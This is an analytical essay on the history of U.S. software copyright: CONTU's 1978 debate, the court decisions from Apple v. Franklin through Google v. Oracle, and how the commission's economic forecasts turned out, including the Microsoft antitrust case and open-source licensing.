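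Hersey put more weight on who had asked for copyright. Large equipment manufacturers had lobbied the commission, while ADAPSO, which represented the independent software firms, did not testify. He suspected that the manufacturers wanted to tie their software to their own machines. CONTU's *Economic Effects of Program Copyright* argues that antitrust law is the right remedy for such tying. Hersey also acknowledged that ADAPSO had written in support of the subcommittee's recommendations, so the independent firms seem to have been mildly in favour.

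His point about piracy was stronger. He wrote that the commission had not received a single explicit case, in all its hearings, of a computer "rip-off" that laws other than copyright could not remedy. A Stanford Research Institute study of 168 computer crimes had not found one either. This was a gap in the majority's evidence, though people studying computer crime were probably not looking at hobbyists. In February 1976 Bill Gates had published an open letter complaining that fewer than one in ten owners of the Altair, an early home computer, had bought his company's version of the programming language BASIC, and that most people using it had not paid.

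By October 1980 the industry's views had changed. *Information Processing*, a press report from that month, quotes executives who thought copyright legislation mattered more than winning the patent cases then before the Supreme Court.

CONTU was right to pay for research on the amount of copying and the industry's need for protection, since both were questions of fact. But the commissioners could survey only existing companies, and the decision would mostly affect a market that was just beginning.

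### Nimmer's fallback test

Nimmer, who had written the leading treatise on copyright, voted with the majority but shared some of Hersey's doubts. In *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Nimmer*, he complained that every reason the majority gave for protecting programs applied equally to the tangible expression of any original idea. On that reasoning, copyright would become a "general misappropriation law" and extend into areas covered by patents. He also thought this might stretch the Constitution's words "authors" and "writings" too far.

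He therefore described a narrower rule that Congress could adopt if protecting all software proved "unduly restrictive". It would protect only programs that produce works which themselves qualify for copyright.

Under this test, a computer game program would be protected because the moving pictures it puts on a screen are an audiovisual work. A program that controls traffic lights would not be protected, because red and green lamps are not a work of authorship. If one city paid for such a program and another city copied the tape, the first city could not sue for copyright infringement.

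The test is harder to apply when the two are combined. Suppose a company sells a simulator for training traffic engineers that shows a junction on a screen and uses the same timing routine as the real lights. The simulator passes the test, but Nimmer said that if a controller also printed written instructions, only "that particular aspect" of it would be protectible, which suggests that anyone could still copy the timing routine for use in the street. A court would then have to separate the parts of the simulator that help make pictures from those that do not. Compilers are harder still, because a compiler's output is another program, and whether the compiler passes would depend on what that program does.

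The majority rejected the test for three reasons. It would protect a text editor but not a program that monitors patients in intensive care. It would make protection depend on how people used a work, which the 1976 Act does not do. And companies would get around it by making every program print something.

Nimmer had already largely answered the last objection by limiting protection to the part that did the printing. The hospital example is less damaging than it sounds, because Nimmer was trying to keep copyright from covering machinery, however useful, and not to rank programs by importance. A better objection follows from the majority's own argument about costs. A traffic program may cost as much to write as a game and is just as cheap to copy, so under the test some developers would go without protection they needed as much as the others did.

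*Copyright in Computer-Readable Works*, Roy Saltman's October 1977 study for the government's National Bureau of Standards, recommended another possible compromise. Copyright would belong to the source code, and object code would count only as a copy of it. Programmers who registered would have to disclose the program and, if the Copyright Office did not already have them, manuals for the language it was written in. Saltman thought that copyright owners owed the public this disclosure in return for legal protection. It would partly address Hersey's complaint about secrecy.

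The four proposals would have treated the game and the traffic controller as follows:

| Proposal | Game: source code | Game: object code | Traffic controller: source code | Traffic controller: object code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTU majority | protected | protected | protected | protected |
| Hersey | probably protected | free | probably protected | free |
| Nimmer's fallback | protected | protected | free | free |
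| National Bureau of Standards | protected | protected as a copy | protected | protected as a copy |

### "Copyright" or "beanbag"

Keplinger (1977), a senior member of CONTU's staff, described the dispute over software in *Computer Intellectual Property Claims* while it was still going on. Hersey had attached his own bill to the 1977 draft, proposing a separate right for software that would protect both the expression in a program and its innovative ideas. According to Hersey, some supporters of copyright said it was only semantics whether people called the protection "copyright" or "beanbag", and that if the two kinds of protection were similar, it was easier to bend copyright law than to write a new statute.

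Part of the dispute was about words. The subcommittee first classed object code as a derivative work, then as a literary work, and finally as a copy. Hersey took these changes as a sign that no copyright term fit. The labels changed without either side learning anything new about computers. Both sides agreed that a machine ran the code and that an expert could decipher it with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether to call that "communicating" with a reader.

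The draft definition included both views of a program. It described a series of "statements or instructions", which sounds like a text, for use with a computer "to bring about a certain result", which sounds like a machine. Keplinger explains that the subcommittee avoided jargon so that the definition would not tie the law to the equipment of the time.

But the name also brought copyright's rules, under which protection is automatic and free and lasts for decades. The New York economists had suggested that "very short but very tight protection" might suit software. Congress could have written that into a new statute fairly easily, but under copyright it would have had to make an exception for one kind of literary work. A new statute, however, would have had no case law, and judges would have had to work out the meaning of every phrase in it. The majority's choice gave them nearly two centuries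 of decisions to draw on, though almost none concerned texts that ran machines.

Hersey left his bill out of the recommendation in his final dissent. By then he thought that contracts, trade secrecy, the occasional patent and perhaps a computer crime bill then before Congress would be enough to protect software. He asked Congress only to declare that copyright does not cover a program in a form that can control a computer. His position was now simpler but probably less persuasive, because he no longer offered anything new to sellers of over-the-counter programs, which were hard to keep secret.

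### Writing for machines

Hersey, a novelist, believed that copyright existed to protect communication between people, and that a law treating machines as readers would weaken the public's sense of the difference between people and machines. He invited Congress to ask "any citizen in the street" whether a chip in a car's emission control was a copy of a literary work. He had been reading Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and commission witness, who warned that many people were coming to see humans and computers as two species of information processor. Hersey called this concern "the heart of the matter" and thought it more important than the economics.

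The majority gave two replies in CONTU's *Cultural Effects of Program Copyright*. The first was that copyright does not judge merit. Justice Holmes upheld copyright in a circus poster in 1903 because he did not think lawyers should decide which pictures were worth protecting, and the law also covers picture postcards and videotaped wrestling. The second was that any dehumanizing effects came from how people used computers, not from which law protected the programs. The majority said Hersey's reasoning could also be used to oppose patents on car parts because some cars burn too much petrol.

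The first reply misses Hersey's point, which was about a work's audience, not its quality. A terrible novel would qualify because it is addressed to a reader, and a brilliant engine-control program would not. The second reply is stronger because few people know what legal category the chip in their car belongs to, and Hersey had no evidence that the category would change how they thought about themselves.

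Even so, the two sides disagreed about the purpose of copyright, which no survey could have settled. The majority saw it mainly as a way to pay people for work that is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Hersey thought it was for works that one person makes for another to read, see or hear. Someone who agrees with him could accept all the majority's claims about costs and still think copyright shouldn't cover a program that controls traffic.

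Rhoda Karpatkin, the director of Consumers Union, added a three-paragraph opinion, *Dissent of Commissioner Karpatkin*. She did not agree with everything Hersey had written, but shared enough of his doubts to join him. She thought the seriousness of the issues mattered more than whether her opinion counted as a dissent or a concurrence. She also recorded that William Dix, a librarian on the commission who had died before it finished, had shared Hersey's concerns. Karpatkin offered no arguments of her own, but her dissent meant that four of the thirteen voting members had expressed reservations, including two of the four who represented the public.

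### Leaving the line to judges

Everyone on the commission agreed that copyright had to stop somewhere short of the process a program carries out. The majority considered it clear infringement to photocopy a printed program, print one out from someone else's tape, or duplicate the tape. In its view, copyright stopped applying only when the processor took in the instructions one at a time and turned them into electrical impulses.

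Beyond such cases, CONTU wrote, new uses of programs might make the line "more and more difficult" to draw, and trying to draw it in 1978 would be "futile". It left federal judges to draw the line case by case.

Hersey answered that Congress could and should draw the line immediately, at the moment when a program becomes capable of running a machine. He listed three places where that moment might fall: when a compiler turns source code into object code, when someone loads the program into a computer, or when a programmer first translates ordinary language into a formal programming language. The last option would exclude most source code from copyright. Hersey also noted that some programs already kept natural language until they were entered into the computer. His line still needed a good deal of work before anyone could use it, and he suggested that Congress take technical advice on the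 exact point.

The majority's delay in drawing the line between expression and process mattered little for plain duplication, because someone who copies a whole tape takes the text wherever the line falls. The harder case is a rival who studies a successful program and writes another with the same structure, commands or screens, without copying any code. None of the majority's worked examples covers this case, so they gave judges little help in deciding which parts of such a program were expression and which were process.

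Postponing the question also meant that companies would have to write and sell software without knowing what they owned until somebody sued. Hersey quoted Robert Nimtz of Bell Laboratories, who expected the uncertainty to push owners into "even deeper secrecy", with encryption, restrictive contracts and other ways of locking competitors out.

There was still a case for letting courts draw the line, because judges would see real programs and real disputes, whereas the commissioners would have been guessing. Congress could also have corrected mistakes as they appeared. The majority asked for periodic reviews, frequent enough to keep the law from becoming as outdated as the 1909 Act, but Congress did not put a review clause in the 1980 software amendment. *Symbols, Systems, and Software as Intellectual Property* (Armstrong, 2018) found that recent court decisions had unsettled the scope of software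 copyright again, and asked whether it was time for a second CONTU.

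## How courts drew the line in software that CONTU left to them, 1980 to 2021

Congress enacted CONTU's advice on software within two and a half years, with little discussion. The copyright amendment is section 10 of *Public Law 96-517* (1980), an act "to amend the patent and trademark laws". Much of the rest of the act dealt with re-examining patents and with who should own inventions made with federal money.

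A House subcommittee took testimony on the copyright provisions on two days in the spring of 1980. The testimony fills about fifteen pages of a hearing record at least 700 pages long, judging by the page references in *Copyright and Computer Programs* (Patry 2003). In *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine*, CONTU's former executive director supported the software bill and reviewed the commission's history and recommendations, but he did not discuss where protection for a program should stop. Kelso and Rebay (1983) found in *Problems of Interpretation under the 1980 Computer Amendment* that Congress changed only one phrase of CONTU's text, in the new section 117 on running and backing up programs, and added no significant comment.

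The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law Amended Regarding Computer Programs* (1981) gives the definition of a computer program as a "set of statements or instructions" used "directly or indirectly in a computer" to "bring about a certain result". Patry traced these words to the Information Industry Association, a trade group that submitted them to a House subcommittee in May 1975, a year before CONTU saw them. This weakens Litman's view that the amendment was an exception to the habit of letting industries write copyright law, although CONTU did at least examine the wording in public.

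Because Congress had debated the statute so little, judges treated CONTU's report as the explanation of it. The report did not draw a line between a program's expression and its process, so judges had to work from section 102(b), which excludes methods from copyright, and from *Baker v. Selden*.

### Apple's operating system

Franklin Computer, a company with about 75 employees, designed its ACE 100 to run software written for the Apple II. To make this possible, it copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs, which manage a computer's internal work. One of the copies still contained the name of an Apple programmer, who had hidden it in the original. Apple said the fourteen programs took 46 person-months to write and cost more than $740,000. Franklin admitted the copying but argued that nobody could hold a copyright in an operating system. The trial judge also had doubts about whether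 such programs could be copyrighted, and refused to order Franklin to stop while the case continued.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed that decision. Judge Sloviter (1983), in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*, pointed out that the new definition covers instructions used "directly" in a computer, and that a computer can directly use only object code. This settled Hersey's main objection as a matter of law. She also held that a program stored on a chip could still be copyrighted. Franklin argued that an operating system was a process or a machine part, which copyright does not protect under *Baker v. Selden*. Sloviter replied that Apple claimed only the instructions, and that a manual for a complicated machine does not lose its copyright because people use it to run the machine.

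To separate idea from expression, Sloviter asked whether someone could write a different program that did the same job. Franklin's vice-president of engineering had spent 30 to 40 hours considering this for one start-up program and decided it was impossible. Other companies' software entered Apple's program at many fixed points, and a compatible version would have to match them all. Sloviter called full compatibility "a commercial and competitive objective" with no bearing on the question.

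The result is easy to defend, because Franklin had duplicated whole programs, the kind of infringement that CONTU expected to be most common. Franklin's witness conceded that the company could probably have rewritten several of them. The remark about compatibility is less convincing. Once thousands of customers own software that needs a signal at a certain point, a competitor can't choose another way of "expressing" that signal.

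### A dental laboratory's paperwork

Rand Jaslow wanted a computer to handle the paperwork of his family's dental laboratory in Pennsylvania. He failed to write a program himself, so in 1978 he hired a software company. Its programmer, Elaine Whelan, interviewed staff at several laboratories and wrote Dentalab, which dealt with orders, stock and billing. She later set up her own company, and Jaslow sold Dentalab for her on commission. In 1982 he began writing a similar program in another language, for the smaller computers that many laboratories owned. By the autumn of 1983 the two sides were suing each other.

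Whelan did not allege that Jaslow had copied any code. Her expert testified that most of the file structures and screens were virtually identical and that five important routines, including invoicing and the end-of-month procedure, worked in almost the same way. Jaslow's expert found that the programs used different algorithms and programming styles, but conceded that they had structural similarities.

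Judge Becker (1986), in *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al*, held that the purpose of a useful work is its idea, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. The purpose of the Dentalab program was to help run a dental laboratory. Competing programs did the same with other structures, so Dentalab's structure was expression and Jaslow had infringed. Becker also gave an economic reason similar to CONTU's argument about costs. Coding made up only about a fifth of the cost of developing a program, so a copyright limited to the code would leave the programmer's most valuable work unprotected.

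Becker's rule is seriously flawed because its result depends on how broadly the judge describes a work's purpose. If the purpose of Selden's book was to keep a county's accounts, his ruled columns were unnecessary, since clerks already had other methods, and his widow should have won. Becker avoided this result by treating Selden's particular method as the book's purpose, but he described Dentalab's purpose much more broadly.

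### Three steps for comparing programs

Claude Arney left Computer Associates in January 1984 to work for a competitor, Altai, and took copies of his old employer's source code. Both companies sold programs that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. Arney secretly used the code to write a component that let Altai's program run on different operating systems, and about 30 per cent of it was copied. His new colleagues apparently found out only when Computer Associates sued in 1988.

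Altai then locked Arney's copy away and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the component to rewrite it, which took about six months. Altai accepted a judgment of $364,444 for the old version, but Computer Associates argued that the new one also infringed because it still had the same structure.

Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, rejected Becker's approach for the federal appeals court in New York. A program consists of many routines, each with an idea of its own, so a court cannot pick out one overall purpose and call everything else expression. Walker also relied on a 1991 Supreme Court decision that hard work alone does not earn a copyright, which undercut Becker's argument about protecting a programmer's most valuable efforts. He recommended three steps:

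1. abstraction, in which the court works back from the code, through routines and larger modules, to the program's overall purpose;
2. filtration, in which it removes ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and anything in the public domain;
3. comparison, in which it checks whether the defendant copied any of what remains, and how important that part is to the whole program.

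Suppose a town has a tool library that lends out drills and ladders, and a small company writes a program to run it. A competitor studies how the program is organized and then writes its own in another language, without copying any code. Abstraction gives the court several levels to examine, from single instructions up to the general aim of keeping track of tools. Nothing drops out yet. Filtration then removes most of the structure:

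| Part of the original program | After filtration | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of borrowed tools | removed | an idea |
| Separate modules for loans, returns, fines and reminders | removed | standard in any lending program |
| Quick search through sorted serial numbers | removed | efficiency leaves few practical alternatives |
| Layout of the records from the barcode scanner | removed | the scanner's manufacturer dictates it |
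| Calendar routine from a free program exchange | removed | public domain |
| Reminder system that puts late borrowers into nine groups, each with its own chain of routines | kept | the programmer could have arranged it in many other ways |

The court now compares only the reminder system. If the competitor designed its own reminders, it has not infringed, however similar the two programs look on a flow chart. If it reproduced the nine groups and their routines, the court has to decide how much they matter to the original program as a whole. Under Becker's rule the competitor would probably lose in both cases, because there are other ways to organize a tool library's records.

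In this example copyright protects only the reminder system, even if the search routine is the best work in the program and the reminder system is a clumsy afterthought. Walker accepted that the more efficient a design is, the closer it comes to an unprotected idea. This follows from keeping methods out of copyright, but it can leave a company with little protection for the good engineering it paid for.

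The steps also require technical knowledge that few judges have. The trial judge had appointed his own expert, Randall Davis of MIT. Walker approved, although courts normally ask whether an ordinary observer would find two works similar. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that Altai's rewritten component did not infringe. The operating systems and the programs the component served had required some of the similarities, and others were simple and obvious.

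Walker treated the matter as unsettled. He wrote that courts had been trying to fit "the proverbial square peg in a round hole" and suggested that Congress might want another investigation, "perhaps a CONTU II".

### Taking Sega's games apart

CONTU's majority had left competitors free to reuse a program's ideas, but competitors first had to find those ideas in the object code. An engineer generally has to copy object code and translate it back into a readable form to study it.

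Accolade, a game publisher, wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console. Sega's licence would have made Sega the only manufacturer of Accolade's games, so Accolade bought a console and three game cartridges instead. Its engineers translated the object code, printed it out and compared the three programs to find out what the console required. They described the requirements in a manual, and Accolade then wrote its own games. Sega sued over the copies the engineers had made while studying the code.

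In *Sega v. Accolade*, decided four months after *Altai*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the copies Accolade made to study Sega's programs fell within Sega's reproduction right but were fair use. Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the programs and no other way to see the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Sega's games were creative works, and Accolade had copied them whole, but the court gave that little weight because the copies were only a step towards new games. If the court had ruled otherwise, a company could have kept control of unprotected methods by withholding its source code.

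The judges filled a gap in CONTU's reasoning and treated compatibility as a good reason for copying. But the ruling gives a company only a defence, so the company has to make the copies first and may then have to prove in court that it needed them.

### The Lotus menus

In *A Unifying Theory for the Litigation of Computer Software Copyright Cases*, Conley and Bryan (1985) drew attention to the commands that people use to operate a program. Customers might identify a product by its commands more than by anything else, but it was hard to say who owned which parts of them, because some of the words came from ordinary English and the user decided how to combine them.

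*Lotus v. Borland* was about commands of this kind. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 had 469 of them, such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than fifty menus. Users also wrote macros, which are stored sequences of commands for repetitive jobs. Borland copied none of Lotus's code, but its spreadsheet offered the Lotus menus as an option so that Lotus users could switch without relearning commands or rewriting macros.

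Lotus sued in 1990 and won at trial. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Boston reversed. It held that the menus were a "method of operation", which section 102(b) excludes, and compared them to the buttons on a video recorder. Sloviter had asked whether alternatives existed, but the Boston court considered it irrelevant for a method of operation that Lotus could have chosen other words.

Taken literally, this reasoning goes too far, because every program is in some sense a method of operating a computer. Judge Michael Boudin's separate opinion is more persuasive. He stressed that users had invested their own time in learning the menus and writing macros, and he saw little reason to let Lotus keep them captive because of that investment.

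The Supreme Court took the case and split four to four in January 1996, with Justice John Paul Stevens not taking part. Like the Court's 1975 tie over library photocopying, this one set no national precedent.

### Google's 11,500 lines

Programmers who write in Java can use a large library of ready-made tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers. Each task has declaring code, which gives it a name and a place in the library, and implementing code, which carries it out. When Google built its Android system for phones, it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so programmers could use the commands they already knew, but it wrote the implementing code itself. Oracle bought Java's creator, Sun Microsystems, in 2010 and sued Google the same year, eventually seeking billions of dollars.

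In 2012 the trial judge held that the declaring code and its organization were not copyrightable. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a specialist court in Washington, reversed that ruling in 2014. The court asked what had constrained Sun when Sun wrote the code, and ignored Google's later need to match it, much as Sloviter had ignored Franklin's. A jury found fair use in 2016, but the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict in 2018.

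In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had questioned software copyright as a young professor, wrote the majority opinion. He assumed "purely for argument's sake" that Oracle could have a copyright in the declaring code. He explained that the Court should decide no more than it had to because technology and business were changing so quickly.

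Breyer then found that Google's copying was fair use. Declaring code was closely tied to a way of organizing tasks that nobody could own, and much of its value came from the time programmers had spent learning it. Google had copied 0.4 per cent of the library's 2.86 million lines and used them to build a new system for smartphones, a market where Sun had been unlikely to succeed. Breyer also worried that enforcing the copyright would let Oracle limit what other programmers could create.

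Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, objected that the majority had skipped the main question, whether copyright protects declaring code. He thought Congress had settled in 1980 that it does, by defining a computer program to include instructions used "indirectly" in a computer, as declaring code is. He also thought Android had badly damaged Oracle's market. Amazon had paid for Java in its Kindle readers, then used Android, which was free, to negotiate a 97.5 per cent discount.

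Thomas was right that the majority left declaring code with very little protection in practice, so the Court came close to answering the question it said it was avoiding, whether such code is copyrightable. But his reading of the definition doesn't settle that question either, because an instruction can be part of a program and still be a method of operation under section 102(b). Breyer decided so little for almost the same reason that CONTU had left the line to judges 43 years earlier.

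### The price of leaving it to judges

The courts dealt quickly with plain copying. An appeals court had protected object code by August 1982, less than two years after the amendment, and Sloviter's decision followed a year later. The courts took until 1992 to find a workable way to compare programs' structure. The Supreme Court did not decide a case about interfaces on its merits until 2021, and it then left open whether copyright covers them.

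Meanwhile, companies had to guess what they could copy. For six years after Whelan, a programmer who imitated the organization of a competitor's program risked losing in court, as Jaslow had. Borland fought for more than five years before it knew that it could offer the menus, and Google fought its own case for more than ten. Both could afford to continue after losing in a lower court. A smaller company might have settled or dropped the product, and court records would not show how often that happened.

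The judges corrected their worst mistake without help from Congress. Walker's test replaced Becker's because other courts found it more convincing. But one region's appeals court cannot overrule another's, and the Philadelphia court never formally overruled Whelan. The correction also depended on a suitable dispute arising and on Altai's willingness to defend its rewritten program through an appeal.

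Congress knew about the problem. *Computer Software and Copyright Law* (Weimer 1991), from the Congressional Research Service, described two options. Congress could let judges carry on, or it could write a separate law for software, which had no support in Congress or the industry. A month before Walker's decision, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Finding a Balance* (1992) still listed the proper scope of software copyright among the issues for Congress.

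In 1990 Congress acted on a narrower question by restricting the commercial rental of software. It required the Register of Copyrights to report on the rule within three years and set the rule to expire in October 1997. Congress did nothing similar for the scope of protection, so the courts' rulings on scope stood unless the courts changed them.

### Miller and his critics

Arthur Miller, who had chaired CONTU's software subcommittee, defended its choice in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1993. His title ended with the question "Is Anything New Since CONTU?", and he largely answered no. He argued that programs were difficult, but that judges had separated ideas from expression in novels and plays for generations and could do the same for software. He thought a special statute would only have replaced familiar doctrines with untested ones. Altai supports him on this point, since Walker built his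 test from existing rules on plots, stock scenes and facts.

*A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs* (1994), by Pamela Samuelson and three colleagues, argued that copyright protected the wrong thing. It described a program as a machine made of text, which people buy for its behaviour and which a competitor can imitate with entirely different text. It proposed a short period of protection against close imitation, long enough for a developer to earn back its investment. Samuelson's co-authors included Davis, the court's expert in Altai, and Mitchell Kapor, who had co-founded Lotus. Both had sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1992 report.

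Patry also called software copyright a failed experiment and would have preferred a separate law, but his complaint was nearly the opposite, that judges who disliked Congress's decision had distorted copyright doctrine to remove protection. He pointed out that Baker's forms differed from Selden's, so the 1879 case could not show that copying a form was necessary to use a system. Because Congress had chosen to protect a "set" of instructions, he would ask whether the programmer had selected and arranged them with some originality, and would consider limits only when deciding whether a competitor had infringed. He feared that doctrines distorted to fit software would damage the law for other works.

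Patry has a good point about the definition of a computer program. No other kind of work has to "bring about a certain result" to qualify, and this requirement fits poorly with a rule against protecting processes. His remedy is less satisfactory, because a court can decide that a program's arrangement is original without settling how much of it a competitor may reuse, which was the issue in most of the hard cases.

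Samuelson's diagnosis has held up better than her proposed statute. Since 1992, courts have mostly refused to let copyright control what programs do. This is close to the result she wanted, but they reached it with the kind of doctrines Miller trusted. By 2016, Samuelson herself was proposing refinements to the Altai test.

Later rulings have continued in the same direction. SAS Institute sued World Programming, whose software could run programs that customers had written in SAS's command language, one of the examples Conley and Bryan had used in 1985. The trial judge asked SAS to show what remained of its claim after filtration, and SAS could not satisfy him. The Federal Circuit upheld his decision two to one in 2023. In 2024 the appeals court for the western states held, in a dispute between Oracle and Rimini Street, that a program that operates with another is a derivative work only if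 it incorporates some of the other program's protected expression.

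## How CONTU's economic forecasts for software turned out

CONTU also predicted how the software business would develop if programs had copyright. Its forecasts and assumptions were roughly these:

- Firms that did not make computers would write a growing share of programs, which CONTU called "all but certain".
- Starting a software firm would stay easy.
- Copyright would not let anyone monopolize the market, and no firm was "even remotely close to dominating" it.
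- Protecting programs would have no detectable effect on the prices of consumer goods and services.
- Firms would rely less on trade secrecy as they sold more programs to the general public.

Hersey expected nearly the opposite. He thought companies would guard their programs more closely and that large firms would gain at the expense of small ones. He also predicted that producers, customers and taxpayers would pay more for legal protection.

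### The independents' share

CONTU was right about the independent firms, though their growth had started well before 1978. According to Steinmueller (1995), in *The U.S. Software Industry*, there were a few hundred of them in 1965 and more than 2,800 by 1969. In June 1969 IBM, which made at least two-thirds of large computers, announced it would stop including software in the price of its machines. This meant the independent firms no longer competed only with free software.

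CONTU's explanation was that writing programs took different skills from building computers and needed little capital. Steinmueller adds that manufacturers had reason to welcome the newcomers because more software made their computers easier to sell. Most American manufacturers gradually left software to others, but IBM was still the world's largest seller of packaged software in the early 1990s.

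Packaged software, which is sold ready-made to many customers, had sales of only $20 million to $25 million in 1969. *Data on the U.S. Software Products Industry*, which uses figures from the forecasting firm WEFA Group, puts American revenue at $5.7 billion in 1987 and $16.6 billion in 1993. *Computer Software* estimates that American companies earned more from customized software and services, $38.7 billion worldwide in 1993.

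Many programs were never for sale. Around 1990, manufacturers, government offices and service companies outside the computer business employed more than twice as many programmers and systems analysts as the sector that included software firms. CONTU's forecast therefore holds for the programs people bought, but in-house staff may still have written most of the software in use.

### Easy to start, harder to grow

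CONTU compared two companies to show how cheap it was to enter the software business. Amdahl, which made large computers, spent five years and $45 million before it shipped its first order. Computer Sciences Corporation, a programming firm with annual sales above $100 million, had reportedly started with less than $1,000.

By 1992 this was only partly true. According to *Economics, Intellectual Property, and Software*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, a person working alone could still write an important program, but programs had grown larger and more complicated since CONTU. Selling one to the public usually took national advertising and a staff to answer customers' questions. Many programmers handed their work to software publishers in return for royalties, and small firms often sold themselves to bigger ones.

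The same chapter gives an estimate of 9,000 to 12,000 American software companies. The twenty largest sellers of personal computer software had $3.3 billion in revenue in 1990, but the top five took two-thirds of it, and the leader alone took almost 30 per cent. The encyclopedia article *Software Industry* describes the industry as notably unconcentrated, with many thousands of firms. Both descriptions are accurate because a customer who needs an operating system can't use a payroll program instead, so one firm may dominate a product even though the industry as a whole has many firms.

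The internet later made distribution cheap again. When Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, Instagram had thirteen employees. Its founders had needed very little capital, as CONTU would have expected, but they reached their customers through Apple's and Google's app stores and then sold the business to a much larger company.

### The hundred accountants

CONTU's economic analysis left out network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as more people use it. The legal scholar Peter Menell wrote in 1989 that the commission had "entirely overlooked" them. *Economics, Intellectual Property, and Software* criticizes the omission less harshly, because economists had written little about network effects by 1978 and mass-market software barely existed.

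Suppose a town's 100 accountants all use program A and often exchange files. On its own, A is worth $100 to each accountant. Every colleague with the same program adds $1, so each accountant gets $199 of value. A new company releases program B at the same price. B is worth $130 on its own, but it can't read A's files.

An accountant who switches alone gets $130, which is $69 less than now. If all 100 switched together, each would get $229, which is $30 more than now. Nobody wants to go first, so the town may stay with the worse program. The next accountant gains by switching only after 35 others have moved. A's existing customers, called its installed base, protect its seller even if the seller stops improving the program. The seller could also charge up to $69 more than B's seller before any accountant would gain by switching alone.

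If B could read A's files, the first accountant to switch would get the full $229 at once. Courts' treatment of compatibility therefore mattered greatly to competition. The rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas didn't settle the economic question, because a competitor could be free to use every idea in A and still fail to attract customers if its program couldn't read A's files.

Network effects can also draw users away from an old product to a new one. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that if early users like the new product enough, others may rush to follow and leave the old product's remaining customers stranded. So a large installed base does not prove that people are using the wrong program.

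### *United States v. Microsoft*

In 1998 the federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. In his 1999 *Findings of Fact*, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers had been above 90 per cent in every year of the previous decade, and had recently been at least 95 per cent.

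The accountants' problem also arose with Windows, in a slightly different form. Customers wanted an operating system with plenty of programs, and developers wanted to write for the system with the most customers. More than 70,000 programs ran on Windows. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars persuading developers to write for its rival system, OS/2 Warp, which at its peak had about 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market. IBM gave up the attempt in 1996.

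Copyright was necessary for Microsoft's monopoly, because without it anyone could have sold copies of Windows. But it wasn't sufficient, since thousands of other companies owned copyrights in programs that customers could easily do without. A generous rule on compatibility might not have rescued IBM either. IBM had tried to reproduce the interfaces that programs use to call Windows, but there were thousands of them and Microsoft kept adding more.

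CONTU's statement that no firm was close to dominating the field was probably accurate in 1978, when Microsoft had about a dozen employees, but it mistakenly treated low barriers to entry as lasting. Hersey was right that a large firm would gain great power, but he expected computer manufacturers to use copyright to tie software to their own machines. Instead, Microsoft, a software company, gained power over the manufacturers. IBM calculated in 1995 that its personal computer division would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its sales volume if it did not install Windows 95.

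CONTU had received a proposal to prevent the danger Hersey described. In *An Analysis of Computer and Photocopying Issues*, Breslow, Ferguson and Haverkamp recommended giving copyright in software to small firms but not to large hardware manufacturers. CONTU replied that a manufacturer could avoid the rule by setting up a separate company to write its programs. A worse problem, visible only later, was that the rule would have denied copyright to IBM and given it to Microsoft.

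The commission thought antitrust law was the right remedy for abuses of this kind. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, though it overturned an order to break up the company. Microsoft had argued that copyright entitled it to restrict what manufacturers did with Windows. The judges rejected this, comparing it to a claim that people can't be liable for how they use their own baseball bats. CONTU was right about the law, but the remedy was slow. Microsoft had begun its campaign against the browser company Netscape in 1995, and by the time a judge approved a settlement in 2002, Netscape had lost most of its users.

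### What customers paid

CONTU estimated that a firm spent one or two dollars of every $100 of income on data processing, and only one to four cents on packaged software. It reasoned that any part of the software spending due to legal protection would have no noticeable effect on the price of what the firm sold.

This is probably still right for a loaf of bread. But the calculation treated software only as a cost of making other things, and by the 1990s millions of households were buying it for themselves. A 1997 Microsoft study found that the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but would earn the most revenue at $89, so Microsoft chose the higher price. Jackson saw this freedom to set prices as a sign of monopoly power. He also found that the data could not show whether Microsoft was charging the full monopoly price for Windows. He reasoned that even a lower price would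 not disprove that power, because Microsoft might have kept the price down to attract more users and earn more later.

Whatever the right figure for Windows, copyright can only work by raising the price of packaged software. CONTU argued for protection because developers had to recover their costs from many buyers, so it should have expected those buyers to pay more.

### Secrets and shared code

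Hersey was largely right about secrecy among companies that sold programs. Most kept their source code private and delivered only object code, often with a licence that forbade customers to study it. Copyright registration disclosed little source code, because Copyright Office rules let an applicant whose program contains trade secrets deposit only the first and last 25 pages, with some passages blacked out. Later, many companies ran their programs on their own servers, so customers did not receive the object code either.

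But neither side foresaw that programmers would use copyright to keep source code public. Richard Stallman, a programmer who objected to secret software, published the General Public License in 1989. It works in four steps:

1. The programmer owns the copyright automatically.
2. She publishes the source code and lets anyone run, copy and change the program.
3. As a condition, anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms.
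4. A company that ignores the condition has no permission to distribute the program, so it infringes her copyright.

In 2008 a federal appeals court supported this reasoning in a dispute about software for model railways. The software had a different open-source licence, which required anyone redistributing the program to credit the authors and identify changes. The judges held that breaking such conditions could infringe copyright and not merely breach a contract.

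Stallman's licence depends heavily on copyright. Some others, such as the MIT licence, require little more than a copyright notice and would be less affected if copyright disappeared. Under Hersey's proposal, which left object code unprotected, a company could probably have changed a program shared under Stallman's licence, sold the object code and kept its improvements secret. Even with copyright, a company that changes such a program and runs it only on its own servers does not have to publish anything, because it has not distributed the program.

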